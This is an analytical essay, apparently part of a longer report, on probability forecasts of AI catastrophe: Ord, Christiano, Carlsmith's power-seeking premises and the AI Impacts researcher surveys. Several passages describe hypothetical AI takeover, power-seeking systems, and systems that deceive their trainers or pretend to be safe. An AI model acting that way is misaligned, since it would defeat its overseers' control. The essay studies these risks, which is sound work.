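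Hadshar in effect ran a second sensitivity test by replacing Cotra's inputs with forecasts by the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and keeping everything else the same. The superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, which moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. The spending forecast caused most of the change. The superforecasters' median for spending on a single training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and developers had already exceeded that by 2023.

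Cotra could have asked for such forecasts in 2020, and some would have resolved within a few years. She would have learned from them how much informed people disagreed about the inputs, but the forecasts of spending would have moved her date further from the newer estimates.

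## Percentages attached to accounts of the century: Ord, Christiano and Carlsmith

Cotra calculated her date from inputs that readers could replace with their own. Several of the best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe are instead prose accounts of the century with percentages assigned by judgment. To assess them, a reader has to examine the reasons for each number and which outcomes the forecaster chose to list.

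### Ord's 1 in 10

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. By existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia. In the same table, he gave 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 to others such as nanotechnology. His total is 1 in 6, close to the roughly 18% that these risks give if they are independent.

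Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task have about a 1 in 2 chance of arriving within the century. His final figure of 10% therefore implies a chance of about 1 in 5 that such agents, once they exist, cause a catastrophe. He defended the 1 in 5 estimate by explaining how hard it is to give machines human values, but that explanation would fit 1 in 10 or 1 in 2 just as well, which would have made the final figure 5% or 25%.

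Ord warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post, called even this margin surprisingly precise for such a subject. One commenter said the factor probably comes from Ord rounding many of his figures to the nearest power of ten, so that "1 in 10" stands for anything between about 3% and 32%.

Rounding this coarse makes it hard to tell whether new evidence has changed the forecast, because a forecast could rise from 5% to 20% and still round to 1 in 10. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed five years of developments in AI. He thought the move from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects, partly because language models are not inherently agents and were trained on a great deal of text about human values. He counted the race between large companies as bad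 and the new interest of governments as good, and concluded that none of his figures had "moved that far".

In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he took to mean AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. His 80% interval ran from about three years to more than 100, which puts the chance of arrival within a century at nearly 90%. If the implied 1 in 5 still holds, and if transformative AI in this sense is close enough to the event in his book, the risk is now almost 18% instead of 10%, though 18% also rounds to 1 in 10.

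The 2020 forum post raises a more basic problem, that Ord doesn't say exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It could mean systems that pursue their own goals, follow instructions but make catastrophic mistakes, or obey a malicious owner. It could also include systems that serve what humanity mistakenly thinks it values, or that do harm indirectly, for example by destabilising nuclear deterrence. Ord mostly discusses systems that seize control for their own ends. If his 10% covers only those, his total for AI should be higher, and no other row in the table clearly includes the other kinds.

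### Christiano's overlapping outcomes

Christiano's 2023 forecast, mentioned in the first section, avoids some of this ambiguity by assigning separate probabilities to several outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how these probabilities are related.

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems people build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
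| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other mass death, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano's probability of "doom" is 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome the word refers to. A month before he published these figures, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 10–20%. He may not have changed his mind in between, because that range fits his probability of takeover by systems that people build.

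Christiano acknowledged that he offered little justification for his numbers. He called them best guesses with half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Moving from 33% to 66% would normally take evidence with a Bayes factor of 4, but he might do it without any new evidence. Only the 15% for systems that people build related to his own research, and he advised readers not to defer even to that.

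In replies to readers, he explained why the figure isn't nearer to 0 or 100%. He thought it quite unclear how hard it would be to prevent a takeover. Nobody knew, for example, whether AI systems would learn to deceive the people training them, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones. He had little sympathy for people who were confident in either direction.

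The forecast also depends on what people do about the risk. Christiano gives 15% on the assumption that people make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. If they made no effort, he would put the probability at about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" is a coherent scenario, since companies want their products to behave well anyway. Because the 15% already includes the effect of prevention, it does not show how much prevention is needed.

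### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) did much more to justify his numbers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He considered what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science or strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He divided the route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

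| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
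| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for and against most of the premises. He took the 65% for premise 1 from his own view of AI progress, which drew on work at Open Philanthropy, so it doesn't independently confirm forecasts such as Cotra's. He doubted premise 2 because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning. On premise 3, he thought that training hard against visible misbehaviour might help a lot, and that liability and regulation would discourage companies from deploying doubtful systems. But he also expected some developers to be reckless, and some systems to pretend to be safer than they were.

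He expected earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings, which lowered his probability for premise 4, but he was pessimistic that countries would cooperate. For premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

He described the result as unstable. With low and high values for the premises it ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new values for the premises. Raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would be enough to reach 10%, and none of them moves by more than 11 points. Readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about, although separating the premises was meant to make such changes visible.

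Carlsmith also gave two reasons to distrust his own judgment. He suspected that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, and he said that the people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers but couldn't say by how much.

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects those that the reviewers agreed to publish. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002%, given by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, given by Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time. Kokotajlo gave 65%.

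The premises help to explain some of these disagreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4 but arrived at 0.5%. He gave premise 1 only 25%, premise 5 only 20%, because he expected people to correct misbehaving systems more easily, and premise 6 only 50%, because the values of uncorrected systems might be nearly right or even better than ours. Ben Garfinkel reached almost the same total, 0.4%, but disagreed most with Carlsmith about premise 3. He gave it 15% because he thought it might be easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Evidence that changed Garfinkel's mind about premise 3 would therefore not change Aschenbrenner's forecast, even though their totals are close.

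*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the argument differently. It replaces premise 3 with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, which is much easier to accept because it does not address how hard it is to build a safe system. It adds a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. A forecaster who used this list would answer different questions and could easily reach a different overall probability.

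### How the list of outcomes moves the numbers

Psychologists have shown that the probabilities people give depend on how the possibilities are divided up for them. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to divide 100 cases of a car failing to start among possible causes. One group saw six named causes, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh category, "all other problems", to which it gave 8%. Another group saw a list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three causes 39%, so the second should have given about 47% to "all other problems", but it gave only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

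Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, attributed such results to partition dependence. They proposed that people start by giving every listed outcome an equal probability and then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis.

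Suppose, in a simple version of this theory, that someone believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and her answer gives 20% weight to an equal split among the listed outcomes and 80% to that belief. If the list contains only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she says 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. If it has one catastrophe and four kinds of good future, she says 12%. If it has four kinds of catastrophe and one good future, her answers for the four catastrophes add up to 24%.

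Christiano's 46% is the sum of his probabilities for several kinds of bad future, while the 54% for everything else is not subdivided. By this theory, his list would push the total up. But nobody has measured how strong the effect is for someone who has thought about the subject for years, and his total might change very little if he also had to name four kinds of good future. Anyone could test this quickly by giving the two lists to different groups of forecasters.

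Definitions can have a similar effect. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader pointed out that a narrow definition of misalignment leaves some dangers out of the estimate, which makes it look reassuring. For instance, Carlsmith excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. The commenter suggested publishing a broader estimate alongside the narrow one, as Christiano did.

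### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

The conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, is a good reason to break a scenario into steps. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a 1982 test of professional forecasters. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and others the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension, although the second can't be more probable than the first. The invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension. A detailed account of an AI takeover may persuade readers in the same way, and a forecaster who has to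 estimate each step is less likely to be misled by the detail.

Yudkowsky thinks multiplying steps introduces a worse error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each about 50%, for a total of about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove the 2% forecast wrong, but Silver's reasoning was flawed. Surviving four stages would have shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so the fifth should have had a much higher probability.

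The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The probability that all three happen is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³, or about 36%. Each step has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives only 12.5%. That is too low because if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the probability of the second to 82%. If both happen, the probability of the third rises to 89%.

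Carlsmith asks for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, so his method is valid, but people may not be able to follow his instructions. Erik Jenner, commenting on an analysis that multiplied survey answers, thought that many respondents would condition too little on the earlier steps and stay near 50% because anything else feels overconfident. People are also reluctant to say 99%, so a longer list of premises lowers the result even when the forecaster feels nearly sure of each one. Ten premises at 90% multiply to 35%, while ten at 99% multiply to 90%.

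Soares objected that it might be more natural to ask how many things have to go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, similarly thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it might avoid one by 2070. If reaching that state requires six successes, and a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%, the chance of reaching it is only 26%. The same caution would produce a low estimate of risk if the forecaster were listing things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen.

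Carlsmith had already replied to part of this. He pointed out that some outcomes require many conditions, that a shorter argument can hide how many there are, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also gave a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He admitted that this is only weak evidence against a bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had made the versions agree.

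Neither side has shown which way the error goes in Carlsmith's case. A fairer test would randomly assign forecasters to estimate the six premises, the list of things that must go right, or the outcome directly, and compare the resulting probabilities. Without such a test, Carlsmith's method alone isn't a reason to raise or lower his 5%. But it is reasonable to ask any forecaster who multiplies many steps to show how assuming each step changed her estimate for the next.

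### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability also depends on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated what it would be if her argument were sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of the disaster is

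P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The possibility that an argument is flawed matters most when the expert's figure is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 when discussing particle colliders. Suppose that one in a thousand arguments of this quality contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The total chance of disaster is then about 10^−9, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. That is still very small, but 31 orders of magnitude larger than 10^−40.

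The correction also affects very low estimates of AI risk. Thorstad's argument puts the risk at 0.00002%. Suppose he allows a 5% chance that the argument is badly wrong, and that the risk would be 5% if it were. His overall probability should then be 0.25%, over 10,000 times higher. He might answer that the 0.00002% already includes his doubts about his own reasoning, but he would then need to be extraordinarily sure of that reasoning.

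The correction can raise or lower Carlsmith's 5%. With a 30% chance that his framework is badly wrong, the total falls to 3.8% if the risk in that case is 1% and rises to 9.5% if it is 20%. Carlsmith made a small adjustment of this kind when he said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. On his figures, at least one premise fails about 95% of the time, so his adjustment amounts to a risk of between 1% and 2% in those cases.

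The idea that AI systems will seek power usually relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to want it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a catastrophe would require a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Showing that power would be useful doesn't show that a system would pursue it until humanity had lost control. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 lose support, but they could still be true.

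### Can numbers like these guide policy?

The most thorough case against using these probabilities in government is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They say there are only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for human extinction by AI.

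Inductive estimates rely on past cases, as when insurers predict car accidents from records of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about losing control of superintelligent AI. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for present-day AI. The argument is stronger against some parts of a forecast than others. Davidson's reference classes are evidence about when AGI might arrive, which bears on Ord's one in two but not on his implied 1 in 5.

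A deductive estimate relies on a model of how the event comes about. The best example is the estimate of asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can use them to work out how often large ones occur, and can estimate the size that would cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern AI, and there is no comparable theory of either. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates based on the brain's computation, such as Cotra's, much weaker than the asteroid model, and note that they don't address loss of control.

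That leaves subjective estimates, which they describe as guesses. They see little reason to trust a forecaster's guess because of her record, since they too doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI, and they calculate that no realistic record would expose someone who habitually overstates tiny risks. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, so averaging many guesses would preserve a shared bias. The allowance for a flawed argument doesn't help, they think, because no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong.

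They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to those the restrictions would hurt, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They don't object to publishing such forecasts, or to private organisations using them. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. They are more favourable to forecasts of capabilities and economic effects, if the question is clear, because these resolve and forecasters can build up a record.

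Carlsmith's report partly meets their demand for an explanation, because a policymaker can read his reasons for giving premise 3 a probability of 40% and disagree with them. But those reasons don't explain why he chose 40% instead of 20%, and using 20% would halve his overall probability.

A reader of the essay replied that when nobody knows the risk, policies should also be good ones if it turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is a confident judgment about something they consider unpredictable.

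Carlsmith's reply is that people who try to influence the future make bets about it even if they never state a forecast. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. A government that compares costs and benefits should refuse the measure only if it thinks the disaster has less than a 0.2% chance of happening. A minister who refuses it without giving any probability has still acted as though the chance were below 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments don't decide by expected value alone, and that governments owe citizens reasons which a cost-benefit calculation may not supply. That is a fair answer, but someone still has to judge whether a risk is serious enough to act on. Carlsmith's reply establishes that need, but it doesn't show that any published percentage is a good guide to the judgment.

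Numbers also make disagreements easier to see than phrases like "significant risk", which is partly why Carlsmith gave them. But readers can interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would have used the term for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of that.

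The deepest disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on anyone who wants to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom. In the 2026 interview, Ord placed it on the companies, because someone who imposes an enormous risk on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. He lists as a common mistake about AI timelines treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. The unreliability of the forecasts is a reason to leave AI development alone if it is like publishing a book, but a reason to stop it until the builders can show that it's safe if it is like opening a chemical plant beside a town.

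### Whether Ord's figures are too high, and whether that matters

Ord's AI figure is the largest in his table, and the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high because its error was probably upwards. This is the optimizer's curse, which works like the unreported search described earlier. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated such a ranking and found that it overstated the top threat by a median factor of more than 50,000. He stresses that this result isn't rigorous and could be off by orders of magnitude.

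The size of the effect depends mostly on how large the errors are. Suppose ten threats all have the same true risk. With a typical error of a factor of 10, the highest estimate will usually be about 30 times too high. With a factor of 3, as Ord's caption suggests, it will be about five times too high. The effect shrinks further if the true risks differ a lot, or if Ord had good reasons for ranking AI first that didn't depend on his estimates. The effect is a reason to lower his 10%, but how far to lower it depends on how noisy we take his judgment to be.

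Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures in a series of blog essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, arguing that the evidence doesn't support even Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and concludes that a high risk tends to weaken the case for spending heavily to reduce it.

The simplest version of the model explains why. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r. Surviving this century is then worth v/r in total, counting all the centuries that may follow. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r = f × v, whatever the value of r. If r is 1 in 6, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by 1 in 60, and the future is worth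 6v. If r is 1 in 1,000, it raises the chance by only 1 in 10,000, but the future is worth 1,000v, so the project is worth v/10 in both cases.

Ord can avoid this result by holding that the danger is temporary. In his 2024 talk he described a future of "existential security", in which humanity has reduced the risk and keeps it low. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth almost 17 centuries. Most of that value depends on the assumption that later risks are low, and his table covers only the next 100 years.

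People who count only those now alive don't need that assumption. Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused. On this count, the value of preventing a catastrophe is proportional to its probability, so a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% should differ a hundredfold in what they would pay to remove it. Ord has played down smaller gaps, noting that people at 1% and 10% would both treat AI as a global priority and that it doesn't take much evidence to move from one to the other. Moving from 1% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 11, and there is no agreement on what evidence would be that strong for a catastrophe that has never happened.

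## Asking thousands of researchers: the AI Impacts surveys

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed enormously, and a handful of such answers can't show what the field as a whole believes. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has asked the field directly through its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Almost all the questions stayed the same across the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). News reports usually reduce each round to one date, the year by which researchers give a 50% chance that machines will outdo people at everything.

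### Who answered, and how the dates moved

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 15% took the survey. It published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, invitations for that round went to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed the respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

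The table gives the year when the combined forecast reaches 50% for two definitions of human-level AI, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labor".

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI is sometimes given as 2059 and sometimes as 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported 37 years, which gives 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, reported 2047 and described it as 13 years earlier than the previous survey's date, which gives 2060.

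Over eight years, the time remaining until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The date itself moved 19 years earlier, and 17 years of that shift happened after 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved nearly 30 years later. If the researchers' forecasts were well judged, nobody could predict which way they would move next, so the recent movement would not be a reason to expect a date of 2037 in the next round. The HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, but three moves in the same direction happen by chance one time in four. The answers in the latest round were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

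### Two definitions that ought to agree

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asks respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Full automation of labor arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

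Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. But the researchers' combined forecasts put full automation 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey and 56 years after it in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the gap is very unlikely to come from differences between the two groups. Since nobody answered both questions, the forecasts are inconsistent only at the group level.

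In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment would explain a long delay, but the survey question is only about whether people could build the machines. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they suspect that the definitions and the form of the questions both contribute.

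A smaller survey suggests one possible reason. For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete answers. They asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median dates for a 50% chance were 10, 25 and 50 years away, so going from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%. Answers could therefore differ by decades if some people take "every task" to mean nearly all tasks, while the word "occupation" makes others think of the hardest job they know. This is a guess, and neither survey tests it.

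AI Impacts publishes both dates, so the selection happens later, when other people report the results. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that they had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the one for full automation. Someone who hears only that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" can't tell that the same survey also produced a date of 2116 for full automation.

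### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Each respondent gives three points on a curve of HLMI's probability over time. AI Impacts asks half of them how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, and asks the other half how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probability questions were 5, 20 and 50 years, which puts the 50% point in 2043. The median answers to the fixed-year questions were 10%, 30% and 50%, which puts that point in 2063. Sarma and colleagues say framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years, but the dates from these raw medians are 20 years apart.

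The same thing happens with nearer, more concrete milestones. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among people asked instead for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later. Asking about fixed years gives later dates throughout the survey. Nobody knows which wording better reflects what people believe, and only the event itself could show which is more accurate. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both wordings.

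### Turning three points into a curve

The two groups answered different questions, so AI Impacts can't average their answers directly. It first fits a curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year. The curve is a gamma distribution, which is lopsided with a long tail towards later dates. Two adjustable numbers determine its shape, so it can always match two points but usually not three.

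A gamma curve sometimes fits a respondent's answers well. If someone says 10% by 5 years, 50% by 20 and 90% by 50, a curve that passes through the 50% point can reach 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53. Adamczewski found the typical fit acceptable but some fits very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but her fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

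He traced the worst cases to the rule for choosing the best curve, which minimises the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. That rule penalises fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% no more than fitting 60% to a stated 50%. The logarithmic rule he recommends penalises the first error about 26 times as heavily as the second.

Adamczewski then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. His criticism is right about individuals, because the old method sometimes badly distorted their stated views, but it gives little reason to distrust the headline date.

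### Combining the curves

The choice of average matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose five people put the probability of full automation by some year at 0%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 90%. The mean is about 25% and the median is 2%. The real answers for 2040 and 2060 have this shape, with most people near zero and a few very high. The answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so both the mean and the median describe a view that few respondents hold.

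Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had the same problem and counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of their 164 respondents, 15 gave such an answer at least once.

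Many forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, because it is more sensitive to very small probabilities. If two people say 10% and 1%, it gives 3.2%, and if the second says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%. The ordinary mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 in a given year that they push the combined result to 0 or 1 as well. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers and found that the ordinary mean gives about the same result as the geometric method with every answer below 10% raised to 10% and every answer above 90% lowered to 90%. Half the respondents had to name dates for those two probabilities, so it is strange to treat anything more extreme as unbelievable.

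His version uses the median and merges the answers about HLMI with those about full automation. He compared it with the original method on the 2023 data.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts full automation in 2110, while the paper gives 2116. Surprisingly, the merged forecast reaches 80% probability earlier than either of the forecasts it merges. This happens because the median ignores how far the most doubtful respondents are from the others, which produces a narrower curve. Adamczewski says that switching to the median changes the numbers a lot and that his confidence in it as an improvement is "very low".

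He is more confident about merging the two definitions, though only moderately. If they are different wordings of one question, the gap between the answers is a framing effect, and averaging them makes sense, as AI Impacts already does with its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. But if one wording leads people to misread the question, merging mixes good answers with bad ones. Also, no respondent was asked the question that his date of 2073 answers.

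### Asking about extinction

The surveys also ask for the probability that advanced AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording includes outcomes in which people survive, so the answers aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction alone. Each respondent sees one of three versions of the question, one of which is limited to the next hundred years. In 2023, the median for each version was either 5% or 10%. In the 2024 survey, 1,489 people answered the question, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

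Every respondent also divides 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, extinction). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from 2016 as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80% because the median respondent differs from one outcome to the next. The 5% can be quoted on its own, but the five numbers together aren't a typical researcher's forecast. Listing two good outcomes and two bad ones also guards somewhat against the partition dependence described in the last section.

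People who aren't used to probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something much smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods raises the possibility that such an answer stands for 0.01% or even 0.000001%. If everyone who answered below 10% in the 2024 survey really meant almost zero, the median would still be 10%, because 51% of people gave at least that much. The mean would fall by less than 5 points, to no lower than 13%. In 2023, when the median for most versions of the question was 5%, the same assumption would have taken it almost to zero. The 2024 result is therefore less vulnerable to this problem, unless people who write "10%" are exaggerating too.

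The answer scale can also hide small risks, as the 10-point steps did in Tetlock's exercises. AI Impacts could examine both problems by splitting its respondents at random, as it already does for questions about dates, and asking half for a percentage and half for odds such as 1 in 10,000.

People's answers depend on the kind of question as well as the scale. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two findings are compatible, since someone can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation day to day.

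### The people who did not reply

Critics of the surveys have mostly suspected that worried researchers are more likely to take part. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to every author it can find, paying respondents, and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence against this bias is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. People with little interest in the subject seem unlikely to have taken part to push the number up.

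Some researchers may refuse because they dislike the survey. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that this could explain about 10% of refusals, although AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. If it is, these people make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. AI Impacts says the 45th percentile was also 5% for one of its two sets of questions on extinction, so the median for that set would stay the same.

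That calculation assumes that the other 90% of refusers think like the people who replied, which nobody has checked directly, but AI Impacts compared the groups it could identify. In 2023, women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risk estimates.

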